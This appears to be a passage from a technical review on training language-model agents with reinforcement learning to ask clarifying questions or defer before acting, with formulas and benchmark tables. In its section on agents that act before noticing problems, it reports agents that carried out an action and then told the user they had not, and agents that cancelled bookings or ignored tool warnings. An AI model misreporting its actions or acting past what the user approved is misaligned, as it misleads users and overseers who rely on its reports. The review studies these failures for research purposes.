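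Their remedy labels individual steps. A question gets +1 if the user's reply reveals something new and −1 if it doesn't. An update to the agent's estimate gets +1 if the agent's confidence in the true answer rises and −1 if it falls. Within each episode, the method divides λ equally among the positive steps and adds each share to that step's advantage. It also divides λ equally among the negative steps and subtracts each share. If the backup agent asks one useful question and one vague one and then deletes the wrong folder, both questions start with an advantage of −1. With λ = 0.5, the useful question gets −0.5 and the vague one −1.5. With λ = 1.5, they get +0.5 and −2.5, so training reinforces the useful question despite the failure. In the experiments, very strong reweighting often made training collapse.

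The table gives average rewards (out of 100) on three of the seven tasks.

| Task and model | PPO | With labels on questions | With labels on questions and updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference estimation, three attributes per question, Qwen | 18.3 | 32.0 | 80.3 |
| The same, Llama-3.1-8B | 11.0 | 73.0 | 77.7 |
| MediQ, Qwen | 50.5 | 57.3 | 61.3 |
| MediQ, Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5 | 71.8 | 70.8 |
| FloDial (hard), Qwen | 21.3 | 36.0 | 42.3 |
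| FloDial (hard), Llama-3.1-8B | 31.0 | 42.0 | 49.0 |

The method beat plain PPO on all seven tasks with both models, although once by only 0.4 points. A test with corrupted labels suggests that results vary a lot between runs, so some of the smaller gains need repeating. On the first task in the table, flipping 10% of the labels at random lowered Qwen's score from 80.3 to 40.0, but flipping 20% lowered it only to 65.0. With half flipped, the labels carried no information, yet Qwen still scored 30.3, against 18.3 for PPO. Qwen's 62-point gain over PPO with uncorrupted labels is too large for this variation to explain.

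These experiments measure how informative the agent's questions are, not how often it asks them. The remedy compares steps only within an episode that contains both good and bad ones. It has no effect on an episode without questions, so it can't by itself get an agent to start asking. Sampling several rollouts per prompt didn't eliminate self-locking, which also appeared with GRPO.

### Rewarding the question itself

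A more direct approach rewards each clarifying question separately, as soon as the user replies. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with a method called CIGAsk. Their main dataset, PACIFIC, contains questions about financial tables. Of these questions, 16% are ambiguous, for example because the user didn't name the year. GPT-4o played the user, with access to the intended meaning of each question.

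CIGAsk adds two rewards to the usual score for the final answer. One measures how much the user's reply helps a frozen copy of the model predict the correct answer:

information gain = ln P(correct answer, given the reply) − ln P(correct answer, without the reply)

If the backup agent's question raised the probability of the right folder from 50% to 95%, the gain would be ln(0.95/0.50) = 0.64. CIGAsk multiplies this by 0.3, for a reward of 0.19. A vague question that left the probability at 50% would get no reward. The reward applies only to the question, so a good question can be rewarded even if the final answer is wrong.

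The other reward depends on labels that mark which requests are ambiguous:

| Request | Agent asks | Agent doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

Ignoring any effect on the final answer, this bonus makes asking worthwhile when the request has more than a one-in-three chance of being ambiguous. On PACIFIC, an agent that couldn't tell ambiguous requests from clear ones would therefore do better if it never asked.

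Before reinforcement learning, the developers fine-tuned the model on about 1,300 written conversations with clarifying questions. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Asks, ambiguous requests | Asks, clear requests | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm start only | 0% | 0% | 0.581 |
| Then reinforcement learning, answer score only | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |
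| With information gain | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| With the ambiguity bonus | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| With both | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |

The ambiguity bonus accounts for most of the rise in asking. Information gain mainly improves the questions, partly because CIGAsk normalises it over the questions in a group. When questions are rare and a group contains only one, its information gain equals the average, so it gets no extra advantage from this reward. The bonus still helps in that case, because it makes an episode with a question score differently from one without.

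Li, Wu and Meng describe their evaluations as greedy, meaning that the model always takes its most likely next token, and the warm-started model never asked a question in them. Training sampled at a temperature of 1, which also produces less likely outputs, and these probably included some questions, since even the answer score alone raised the rate of asking to 8.7%. The underlying model may not have needed a warm start to sample questions. When a prompt let it choose between asking and answering, it asked a question in response to roughly 33% of ambiguous requests and 41% of clear ones. All the reinforcement-learning variants began from the warm start, so the comparison can't show whether it was necessary.

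CIGAsk also made the agent ask too often. It asked questions on 26% of clear requests, and because clear requests outnumber ambiguous ones by about five to one, roughly 61% of its questions were unnecessary. With the same recipe, a Gemma model asked about 81% of ambiguous requests and only 3% of clear ones, so the problem depends on the model. All the main results come from one random seed.

The quality of the simulated user's replies also mattered. When a 3-billion-parameter model simulated the user, its replies matched the intended meaning in only one of eight cases the researchers checked by hand. The agent trained with it asked about just 46% of ambiguous requests. A 7-billion-parameter simulated user replied correctly in all eight cases and gave nearly the same results as GPT-4o.

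### Training an agent to ask fewer questions

In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) used a similar reward on an agent that asked too often. They trained a separate 1.7-billion-parameter model, the clarifier, to monitor a customer-service agent's tool calls. After each call, the clarifier could ask the user a question or stay silent.

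The clarifier's reward is how much the reply changes the average log-probability per token of a written description of the user's goal. Staying silent gives a reward of zero, and asking a question that brings in only irrelevant information can give a negative reward. The simulated user revealed a detail only when asked about it specifically, so the clarifier could not earn reward by making generic requests for more information.

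The untrained clarifier already asked 4.2 questions per task, so it didn't need a warm start to sample them. Training reduced this to 1.3. A Qwen3-8B agent's average success rate was 17.8% with the trained clarifier, compared with 14.9% with the untrained one and 15.4% with none. Across five agents, the trained clarifier raised average success from 23.6% to 27.3% and added only 0.3 steps per task.

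Most of the gains for individual agents are small. The tests used 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, so the Qwen3-8B agent's 1.8-point improvement in retail corresponds to about two tasks. Asking questions also had little room to help this agent, because it succeeded on only 18% of tasks even when its prompt included the user's full intentions from the start.

The two methods use different scorers. Deng and colleagues use the clarifier itself to judge how much a reply helped, and its reward rose steadily during training. When Li, Wu and Meng replaced their frozen scorer with the model being trained, the rate at which the model asked questions about ambiguous requests fell from 87% to 23%, possibly because the score changes as the model changes. The two studies' tasks and algorithms differ too much to establish when a frozen scorer is necessary.

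### Learning to search for help

The most direct evidence on rare sampling comes from agents that ask a search engine, rather than a person, for help. In *MASH*, Gul, Cardie and Goyal (2025) trained the base version of Qwen2.5-3B to answer factual questions from memory or after searching. A correct answer earned less reward if the agent had searched more than necessary.

The experiments compared three penalties for searching. The mildest reduces the reward a little for each extra search, and an exponential version reduces it more sharply. Under the strictest, every rollout that searched gets zero reward if any other rollout in its group answers correctly without searching, even by a lucky guess.

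The researchers also tested a warm start that taught varied behaviour but not when to search. For each of 1,000 questions per dataset, they randomly chose a target of zero, one or two searches and had a larger model write a solution with that number. The targets did not depend on what the smaller model knew, and 35% of the solutions ended in a wrong answer. The table shows the average number of searches per question after reinforcement learning, first without the warm start and then with it.

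| Penalty | Natural Questions | HotPotQA | 2Wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.81, 1.14 | 1.57, 1.60 |
| Exponential | 1.00, 0.65 | 0.71, 1.07 | 0, 1.53 |
| Strictest | 0.49, 0.64 | 0, 1.10 | 0, 1.64 |

Three of the nine runs without a warm start stopped searching, and two always searched exactly once. No run with the warm start stopped searching. Under the strictest penalty, accuracy on 2Wiki, where most answers require facts from several documents, was 10% without the warm start and 46% with it. Searching was clearly worthwhile under the same reward, and a few varied examples were enough for the agent to learn this during training.

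This comes close to showing that rare sampling prevents learning, but the warm start also taught the agent how to write a search and use the results, which could also explain the outcome. An agent that searches badly gets little reward for searching, as in the example of the ignored reply. On Natural Questions, the strictest penalty produced selective searching without a warm start, so one isn't always necessary.

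Gul and colleagues saw the opposite failure when they replaced the search engine with a helper that always gave the correct answer. Every run learned to ask every time within 50 training steps, whatever the penalty. The best policy would have been to ask only about the questions the model couldn't get right by itself. But always asking brings a decent reward immediately, which creates a version of the abstention trap. Training the backup agent with a simulated user who always knows which folder to delete could likewise teach it to ask every time.

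The trained agent can also abstain if the developer removes the search engine and treats every attempt to search as "I don't know". In this setup, the agent trained on Natural Questions with the strictest penalty abstains on 85% of the questions that the base model always got wrong and 19% of those it always got right. An ordinary ternary reward made the same model abstain on everything within 25 training steps. Unlike abstaining, searching let the agent earn reward on questions it couldn't answer alone.

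### Stopping partway through

A separate estimator can also determine when a model should stop partway through an answer. Like the earlier selector, it doesn't need the model to sample any stops. *Knowing When to Quit* trains a small network to estimate, from the model's internal state at each token, the chance that the finished answer will be right. Generation ends when this estimate falls below the reward for stopping, so with a reward of 0.3, generation would end once the estimate dropped below 30%.

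If the estimates are perfect, this rule never yields less reward than always continuing, because it stops the model only where stopping is worth more. In practice, it improved on older rules that decide at a fixed point. The Phi-3 model normally got 16% of difficult mathematics problems right. When each method stopped on 90% of the problems, accuracy on the rest was 64% with the new rule and 34% with the older ones.

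To prevent a mistaken deletion, an agent has to stop before it acts, whereas stopping late in a mathematics problem wastes only computation. None of the training experiments above trained an agent to pause for confirmation before a permanent change, so they give little evidence about this kind of stop. The question-answering tasks contain no irreversible steps, and the customer-service clarifier speaks only after a tool call has returned, so it can't prevent that call.

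### Agents that act before they notice the problem

Tests of finished agents show why the timing of a deferral matters. *AgentAbstain*, a benchmark by Liu and colleagues, includes a request to cancel a flight and book another, with contradictory instructions for the new booking. Seven of the 17 models cancelled the flight before they pointed out the contradiction, so their explanation, though correct, was of little use to the traveller.

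The models were no more cautious when a task required a change, such as sending an email or deleting a file. They correctly held back on 58.5% of these tasks and 61.8% of those that only asked for information. In 2.6% of all cases where they should have held back, they took the action and then told the user they hadn't. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, this happened in 10.1% and 8.6% of the cases that involved a change.

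On some tasks, the reason to stop appeared only while the agent was working, for example when a tool failed or two records disagreed. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the agent saw the warning in a tool's output and carried on. More questions or checks wouldn't necessarily have helped in these cases, because the agent wasn't using what it had already found. Agents in the self-locking experiments similarly made weak use of replies.

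### How often current agents ask

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaCUABench*, measured how often newer models ask questions while using a web browser. They took 74 tasks from existing benchmarks and had a language model rewrite each one as different people might phrase it. For example, a retired person might leave out a detail or ask to see a draft before the agent sends anything. The same model played that person and answered up to five questions per task. The table shows how often each agent asked at least one question on the rewritten requests.

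| Model | Information tasks | Action tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.0% | 53.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.8% | 49.3% |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 40.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 4.6% | 22.9% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 3.3% | 16.7% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 3.3% | 27.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.0% | 31.2% |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 6.4% |

Information tasks involve finding and comparing facts on live websites, while action tasks involve steps such as booking or sending something on copies of real sites. Agents asked the person far more often on action tasks, but the person's instructions explain much of the difference. On action tasks, agents asked 78% of the time, mostly to confirm, when the person wanted to review the result first, and 16% of the time when the person told them to act.

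Missing details were mainly a problem on information tasks, where the agents rarely asked questions. Of the 609 questions the agents asked in total, only 24% were about something the person had left out. Another 53% were about something the person had already said, and the rest were unrelated to the task's requirements.

It isn't clear that the agents should have asked more. When Li, Cao and colleagues made GPT-6 Astra ask at least one question before acting, its completion score on the rewritten requests went from 0.434 to 0.421, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On action tasks with the original, complete instructions, the score fell from 0.583 to 0.472. In the tasks that went from success to failure, the simulated person had answered with a new condition, such as the wrong year, and the agent had followed it. 78% of the simulated answers added details that weren't in the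 task, so forced questions often introduced new constraints as well as supplying missing information.

The benchmark also shows how an automatic grader can penalise a correct stop. In 138 of the 343 action tasks where a rewritten request scored lower than the original, the agent had stopped because the user asked it to. The grader checked whether the booking or message had gone through and recorded a failure. In one case, the simulated user gave an agent five out of five for preparing a job offer without sending it, but the grader gave it zero. A developer who used the same check as a training reward would teach the agent to ignore such requests.

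### Why a low asking rate doesn't show its cause

A finished model may rarely ask because training sampled too few questions or because the reward discouraged them. The single-logit model from earlier shows how both histories can lead to the same result:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking rate at the start | 1% | 20% |
| Reward for asking, compared with acting | 1 point higher | 1 point lower |
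| Training time to reach a 2% asking rate | 51 units | 50 units |

If both runs stop after about 50 units, each agent will ask about 2% of the time on a benchmark, although only Agent A would benefit from sampling more questions.

Comparing how often a model asks questions in different tasks reveals little about why it rarely asks in some of them. MiniMax M3 asked in 40.3% of action tasks, so it can produce questions. Its 4.6% rate on information tasks could mean that it rarely sampled questions in similar training tasks, that the reward there favoured answering, or that it judged the requests clear enough. The test's instructions and tools can also change the rate, even when the model stays the same.

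Comparing successive models doesn't isolate the effect of policy-gradient training either. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, newer Claude and Gemini models were better at holding back than their predecessors, by 13 and 22 percentage points respectively. Within the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families, newer models were better at acting and worse at holding back. Developers change the training data, rewards and supervised examples between versions, and any of these changes could produce either pattern.

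A developer who had kept the training rollouts could tell the histories apart. Agent A would have asked few questions and received above-average rewards when it did, while Agent B would have asked many early in training and received below-average rewards.

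## Tests of entropy bonuses, exploration bonuses and wider clipping

Agent A asks in only 1% of rollouts although asking earns more, so it would learn faster if it asked more often during training. A developer can try to make it ask more often by rewarding randomness, loosening the limits on each update, rewarding novelty, or inserting questions directly into some rollouts. Researchers have tested the first three mainly on mathematics. Whether any of them would help with deferral depends largely on how strongly they act on an output the model almost never produces.

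### The pull of an entropy bonus

An entropy bonus adds τ × H to the training objective, where H is the policy's entropy and τ is the weight of the bonus. For an agent that asks with probability p and otherwise deletes,

H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

A small increase in p changes H at the rate ln((1 − p)/p), and a small increase in the asking logit changes p at the rate p(1 − p). The bonus therefore pulls on the logit with strength

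τ × p(1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/p)

The logarithm grows from 2.2 to 9.2 as the rate of asking falls from 10% to 0.01%, but p(1 − p) shrinks about 900-fold, so the pull weakens overall. The pull is strongest when the agent asks about 18% of the time.

Suppose deferring earns 0.1 less than acting on average. The reward and the bonus together change the logit at the rate

p(1 − p) × (−0.1 + τ ln((1 − p)/p))

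With τ = 0.01, the two terms balance when the logarithm equals 10, which puts p at 0.0045%. The agent would then ask in one rollout in 22,000, and about one in 2,750 groups of eight rollouts would contain a question. The balance point rises steeply with the weight, to 0.67% at τ = 0.02 and 12% at τ = 0.05.

Che and colleagues derive the same kind of balance for a model that rarely answers. They show that the time needed to reach this balance grows exponentially as the weight shrinks. Most training runs would end long before reaching it.

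If asking is the better choice, the bonus speeds up learning only slightly. With a reward gap of 0.4, an agent that asks 1% of the time at the start needs 270 units of training time to reach 50%. A bonus with τ = 0.01 reduces this to about 249.

The bonus also doesn't favor questions over other unlikely outputs. For the agent that uses one delete command 60% of the time, uses another 39% of the time, and asks 1% of the time, the bonus initially raises the probability of the second command by 0.050 and that of asking by 0.0008, per unit of learning rate and bonus weight.

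The weight of an entropy bonus, τ, is hard to set for a language model because the model chooses each token from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000. If one good token competes with 100,000 useless ones that each earn 0.1 less reward, then at τ = 0.01 each useless token ends up with 0.0045% of the good token's probability, and together they take 82% of the total. A bonus too weak to preserve one rare deferral could therefore still make most of the output nonsense, if training ran long enough for the reward and the bonus to balance.

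In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025) added a plain entropy bonus to GRPO, but entropy rose uncontrollably and the policy became unstable. They instead apply a KL penalty to tokens the model is already nearly certain about. They also order the training problems by semantic entropy, which measures how much the model's sampled answers differ in meaning, and train on low-entropy problems first. This ordering could wrongly treat ambiguous requests as easy. For example, if the backup agent deletes the same wrong folder in every rollout, its answers have low semantic entropy.

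### KL penalties near zero probability

The usual KL penalty also loses its pull near zero probability, as it did in Che and colleagues' collapsed models, because the factor p(1 − p) multiplies it too. It averages ln(π/π_ref) over the policy's own outputs, where π_ref is the reference model's probability. The reversed penalty averages ln(π_ref/π) over the reference model's outputs instead. With weight β and a reference asking rate of p_ref, it pulls on the asking logit with strength

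β × (p_ref − p)

which stays close to β × p_ref however rare asking becomes. The table compares the upward pulls on the asking logit when the reference model asks 1% of the time, with all weights set to 1. The reward column assumes that asking earns one point more than acting.

| Current asking rate | Reward | Entropy bonus | Usual KL penalty | Reversed KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.045 | 0 | 0 |
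| 0.1% | 0.0010 | 0.0069 | 0.0023 | 0.0090 |
| 0.01% | 0.00010 | 0.00092 | 0.00046 | 0.0099 |
| 0.001% | 0.000010 | 0.00012 | 0.000069 | 0.0100 |

When β = 0.01 and asking earns 0.1 less reward, the usual penalty balances the reward at an asking rate of 0.00005%, and the reversed penalty balances it at 0.09%, about 2,000 times higher. Even at the higher rate, fewer than 1% of groups of eight would contain a question.

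Minimising the reversed penalty has the same gradient as supervised training on samples from the reference model. Those samples include examples of asking even after the policy has stopped asking, so the penalty still pulls the policy towards asking. For the same reason, it never pulls the asking rate above the reference model's.

Under a general test from Che and colleagues, a term fails if its slope with respect to p, multiplied by p, goes to zero as p does, because its gradient with respect to the logit then vanishes. The entropy bonus and the usual KL penalty both fail. Adding τ ln p to the objective passes, because that gradient is τ(1 − p), which approaches τ as p goes to zero. If τ = 0.01 and asking earns 0.1 less reward than not asking, this term would hold the asking rate at 10%.

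The developer has to know p to use such a term. This is easy if abstaining has its own token, but hard if the model can phrase a question in thousands of ways. If the term were applied to every prompt, it would also make the backup agent ask 10% of the time when only one folder matches the request.

### Wider clipping

Clipping limits how far the updates from one batch can move a token's probability. If the token has a positive advantage, its gradient becomes zero once the ratio of its new probability to its old one exceeds 1 + ε, where ε is usually 0.2. DAPO raises ε to 0.28 for this upper limit and keeps it at 0.2 for the lower one.

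Suppose the first word of a question has a probability of 1% and the question gets an above-average reward. At the usual clipping limit, training on that batch stops reinforcing the word once its probability reaches 1.2%. At DAPO's limit, it stops at 1.28%. A word that starts at 90% never reaches either limit, because its probability would have to exceed 100%. In *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) counted clipping events in the first ten steps of a GRPO run and found that most involved low-probability tokens.

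The usual clipping limit would still allow fast learning if the agent sampled questions regularly. The word's probability would rise from 1% to 50% in 22 batches if it grew by 20% per batch, compared with 16 batches at 28%. The limit can slow the learning of a deferral that already appears in the rollouts and earns a good reward. Raising it doesn't help when the model doesn't sample the deferral or when a binary reward scores the deferral as a failure.

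When Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the usual clipping limits, its entropy fell from about 0.37 to 0.018. With an upper limit of 0.28, it rose to 0.54. Average accuracy on mathematics was 44.0% with the higher limit, compared with 45.0% with the usual limits, but the share of problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts was 73.8%, up from 71.3%.

The lower clipping limit affects rare outputs that training discourages. If a question has a negative advantage and its first word starts at a probability of 1%, a lower limit of 0.2 stops that probability from falling much below 0.8% in one batch. Jin and colleagues also tried lower limits of 0.28 and 0.12, which would put the floor at 0.72% and 0.88%. Final entropy was 0.016 with a limit of 0.28 and 0.047 with a limit of 0.12. A tighter lower limit could therefore slow the loss of deferral under a binary reward, but the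 reward would still discourage deferral in the next batch.

### Other entropy controls

Jin and colleagues used the same model and training problems to compare several methods that change how much each token contributes to the update. Clip-Cov and KL-Cov limit the updates from tokens that combine a high probability with a high advantage. Another method gives tokens extra advantage where the model's next-token distribution had high entropy. Positive-advantage reweighting reduces the contribution of tokens from above-average rollouts, and its entropy-guided version lowers their weight further whenever entropy drops below a target. The weight of the adaptive entropy bonus in the table also rises when entropy is too low.

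| Method | Average accuracy, mathematics | Solved at least once in 64 attempts, mathematics | Average accuracy, programming and instructions | Final entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.0% | 71.3% | 21.1% | 0.018 |
| Adaptive entropy bonus | 45.4% | 73.8% | 18.0% | 0.31 |
| Upper clipping limit of 0.28 | 44.0% | 73.8% | 18.6% | 0.54 |
| Clip-Cov | 45.0% | 75.8% | 19.5% | 0.21 |
| KL-Cov | 43.5% | 74.4% | 19.2% | 0.20 |
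| Extra advantage for uncertain tokens | 45.5% | 71.0% | 20.5% | 0.017 |
| Positive-advantage reweighting, entropy-guided | 45.7% | 73.2% | 19.4% | 0.19 |
| Dropping some positive-advantage tokens at random | 44.9% | 73.1% | 19.8% | 0.058 |

Average accuracy on mathematics barely changed, but the methods that kept entropy higher solved more problems at least once in 64 attempts. This suggests that they preserved some correct solutions the model rarely produces. Those solutions earned reward whenever they appeared in training, unlike a deferral under a binary reward. Plain GRPO had the highest average outside mathematics. All the training problems were mathematical, so the comparison is weak evidence about what would happen to an agent trained on mixed tasks.

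The clearest benefit of entropy bonuses for deferral may be better calibration. Jin and colleagues' model was less overconfident when trained with fixed entropy bonuses, at weights of 0.001 and 0.002, than with plain GRPO. Better calibration could help an agent choose when to ask, even if the bonus did not make questions more common.

Positive-advantage reweighting could make a rare deferral harder to learn. All three versions that Jin and colleagues tested start by giving positive-advantage tokens no weight. In a group with one question and seven wrong deletions, a ternary reward gives the question an advantage of +2.65. If the agent asks 1% of the time, training only on the deletions reduces the push towards asking by 99%, because the penalty on the deletions mostly makes the agent try other ways of deleting.

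Hao and colleagues explain why these methods behave so differently. Entropy falls when training reinforces likely tokens or penalises unlikely ones, and rises when it reinforces unlikely tokens or penalises likely ones. They derive an estimate of the entropy change at each token, and its rank correlation with the measured change was between 0.61 and 0.72. The covariance estimate used by Clip-Cov and KL-Cov had a rank correlation of at most 0.08.

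Their analysis also predicts that giving uncertain tokens extra advantage will amplify any existing rise or fall in entropy. In their runs, two methods of this kind made entropy collapse faster once it had started to fall. The final entropy of 0.017 in the table is consistent with this.

The most relevant case for deferral is an unlikely token that is penalised. Under a binary reward, a rarely sampled question is penalised when some deletions in its group succeed, so an entropy control that weakens penalties on unlikely tokens would partly protect it. The same control would equally protect a garbled command that failed.

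### Counting how often the model has tried something

A novelty bonus rewards outputs that have rarely appeared in training, rather than randomness in general. *Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced one called MERCI. Exact counting is useless for language because long texts almost never repeat, so MERCI uses a second network to estimate how often the model has been in a similar state.

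Each time a state comes up, the algorithm flips 20 coins, records each as +1 or −1, and trains the network to predict them. If the state has come up n times, the best prediction for each coin is the average of its n results. The expected square of that average is 1/n, so the network's output reveals the count. The bonus for a rollout of l tokens is

B = √((1/l) × Σ 1/nᵢ)

The sum covers only tokens that pass three filters. A token must have one of the highest novelty scores in the rollout, sit next to other novel tokens, and not belong to content that the developers consider noise, which included Python code in the mathematics runs. Zhang and colleagues added the filters partly because a model can collect the bonus through meaningless repetition or rare characters.

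MERCI then measures how far each B lies above the group's average in standard deviations, and sets negative values to zero. If E is the result and A is the ordinary advantage, the new advantage is

the smaller of A + γE and (1 + α)A, if A is zero or positive

the smaller of A + γE and (1 − α)A, if A is negative

Here γ sets the strength of the bonus, and α, a number between 0 and 1, limits how much it can change the advantage.

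The method improved results on mathematics and on writing database queries in SQL. The first row below shows Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. The other rows show results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was trained on a set of SQL tasks called Bird and tested on both Bird and another set, Spider.

| Test | GRPO | GRPO with MERCI | DAPO | DAPO with MERCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
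| Mathematics, average accuracy | 40.5% | 42.2% | 42.2% | 44.9% |
| SQL, Bird | 60.7% | 63.0% | 63.2% | 64.1% |
| SQL, Spider | 74.7% | 78.0% | 76.8% | 77.3% |

MERCI's bonus restored less than a quarter of the variety that training had removed. Before reinforcement learning, the Llama model solved 94.6% of the Spider tasks at least once in 16 attempts. It solved 82.9% after GRPO and 85.6% with MERCI.

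MERCI's formula also amplifies a question only when the reward already favours it, so it can't do so in the two cases where a rare deferral most needs help. If every rollout in a group earns the same reward, A is zero, and the new advantage is zero regardless of novelty. If a binary reward gives a question an advantage of −0.58, the bonus can shrink the penalty but can't make the advantage positive. With α = 0.5, the new advantage is at best −0.29.

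### Bonuses for preference training

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, apply exploration to training on preferences, where the model samples pairs of responses and learns to favour the better one. They prove that a common earlier bonus has no effect on the final policy when combined with the usual KL penalty. With several other penalties, the bonus favours responses that the reference model already produces often.

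Their replacement is a family of bonuses that lower the probability of responses the reference model tends to sample. The simplest adds

κ × average of −π(y) over responses y from the reference model

to the objective, where κ is its weight. In practice, the researchers apply the bonus only to the rejected response in each pair, so that it doesn't make preferred responses less likely.

After three rounds of training with the usual KL penalty, Llama-3-8B-SFT's win rate against the original model was 73.1% without a bonus and 74.3% to 75.0% with one. Adding a bonus raised Mistral-Instruct-v0.3's win rate from 78.4% to between 79.7% and 81.0%. The bonuses made the policy sample more responses that were unlikely under the reference model, but the variety of words and short phrases hardly changed.

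The gains were larger on problems chosen to need exploration. Li and colleagues removed every mathematics problem that Qwen2.5-7B could solve in two attempts and trained on the remaining 12,000. On three test sets, the average share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts was 56.9% without a bonus and between 61.9% and 62.8% with one. Every training pair contained a correct response and a wrong one, so this result shows a benefit on hard problems for which the developers already had a correct response to train on.

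Like an entropy bonus, the simplest bonus has little effect on a rare deferral. If the reference model asks with probability p₀ and the current model asks with probability p, the bonus's gradient on the asking logit is κ × p(1 − p) × (1 − 2p₀), which approaches zero as p does. If a reward model scores a wrong guess above a clarifying question, the question becomes the rejected response, and the bonus makes it even less likely.

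### A novelty bonus for a search agent

In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested a novelty bonus on an agent that searches for information, which is closer to asking than solving equations is. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 200 questions that require searching a small set of documents. A correct answer earned a reward of 1. In one run, a rollout earned an extra 0.1 if it retrieved a set of documents that no other rollout in the batch had retrieved.

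The test used 100 questions in which the second search depends on the result of the first. The original model solved 77 at least once in 64 attempts, the model trained on the task reward alone solved 81, and the model trained with the novelty bonus solved 78. The comparison isn't fair because a memory conflict stopped the bonus run at step 700 of 1,000. At step 850, the model trained without the bonus also solved 78.

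The original model already varied its searches, producing an average of 40 different query sequences in 64 attempts. Training on the task reward alone raised this to 46. A novelty reward therefore had little room to increase variety, so this result is limited evidence about an agent that makes the same choice in 99 of 100 rollouts.

### What a novelty bonus would do to questions

MERCI's tests cover mathematics and SQL, Li and colleagues' cover chat preferences and mathematics, and Zhai and colleagues' cover searching and mathematics. None of these experiments measured whether a model asked the user a question or abstained when it should have, but some of the likely effects on this behavior follow from the formulas.

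Like any other reward on sampled rollouts, a bonus has little effect on actions the model rarely takes and none on actions it never takes. In Granite's mathematics run, a novelty bonus would have applied to only about 19 abstentions.

Exploration bonuses would work better if they counted outcomes instead of tokens, because every wording of a question would count as the same choice. Suppose the bonus is 1/√n for an outcome that has occurred n times. After 1,000 rollouts with an asking rate of 1%, the bonus is 0.32 for asking and 0.03 for deleting. If asking already received 0.4 more reward than deleting, the bonus raises the gap to 0.68 and speeds up learning by about 70%. After 10,000 rollouts at the same asking rate, the bonus adds only 0.09 to the gap.

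GRPO's normalisation can turn a small bonus into a very large advantage. If all eight rollouts in a group fail and only one is novel, that rollout alone receives Zhai and colleagues' 0.1 bonus. By the square-root rule for a lone reward, its advantage is +2.65, the same as a lone correct answer would get.

This could reinforce a question on an impossible task, even under a binary reward, but it would reinforce a misspelled deletion command just as much if that were the only novel rollout. MERCI avoids this problem by normalising novelty separately and capping its effect, but the cap also stops it from helping when all rewards are equal.

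Novelty also doesn't depend on whether asking was appropriate. In the earlier example with a shared logit, where deferring lost 0.35 on average, a constant bonus for asking would have to exceed 0.35 to raise the logit. The agent would then ask more often on every prompt, including the 90% where a question wastes the user's time. A needless question lost 0.5 in that example, so with a bonus above 0.5, even an agent that could tell the prompts apart would gain by asking needless questions.

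A bonus that fades could be more useful. It could keep questions in the rollouts while the network learns which requests are ambiguous, then disappear before needless questions become habitual. If the bonus faded too early, the shared logit would fall again.

### Rewarding the best of several attempts

In *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) encourage variety by changing the training objective to the best reward among K attempts. A response's advantage is the expected best reward in a set of K responses that includes it, minus the expected best reward in a set of K drawn from the other responses.

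Two models were trained on mathematics with K = 2, and the results were compared with those of an earlier method that has the same objective but a different baseline. The share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts rose by 5.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 2.4% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The newer method outperformed ordinary GRPO only with a moderate or large number of attempts.

The best-of-K objective undervalues deferral. In a group with one question, five wrong deletions and two right ones, a ternary reward and a leave-one-out baseline give the question an advantage of +0.43. With the best-of-K objective, that advantage is +0.24 for K = 2, zero for K = 4 and −0.05 for K = 5. A larger K reduces the penalty for wrong deletions because another attempt may succeed, but the backup agent has only one attempt with the user's files.

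### Putting deferrals into the rollouts

The most direct remedy is to make some rollouts defer. A developer could start one rollout in eight with the words of a question, or add an instruction to ask if anything is unclear and then remove that instruction before the update. Prompting can produce many such rollouts. Gu and colleagues raised an untrained model's abstention rate from 19% to 53% by instructing it to check for missing information.

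These rollouts don't come from the policy that the developer wants to train. The standard correction, called importance weighting, multiplies each rollout's contribution by

probability under the policy / probability with which the developer sampled it

If the policy asks 1% of the time and the developer makes it ask in one rollout in eight, each question gets a weight of 0.01/0.125 = 0.08 to correct for this. There are 12.5 times as many questions, but each counts 12.5 times less, so the average update is still p(1 − p) times the reward gap D. Learning is steadier because every group now contains a question, but it is no faster on average.

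Leaving out the correction does. If exactly one rollout in eight asks and the baseline is the group's average, the expected update to the asking logit is

(1/8) × (7/8) × D = 0.109 D

This doesn't shrink when the policy rarely asks. The table shows the training time needed to reach an asking rate of 50%.

| Starting asking rate | Ordinary or corrected rollouts | One question in eight, uncorrected |
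|---|---|---|
| 1% | 108/D | 42/D |
| 0.1% | 1,013/D | 63/D |

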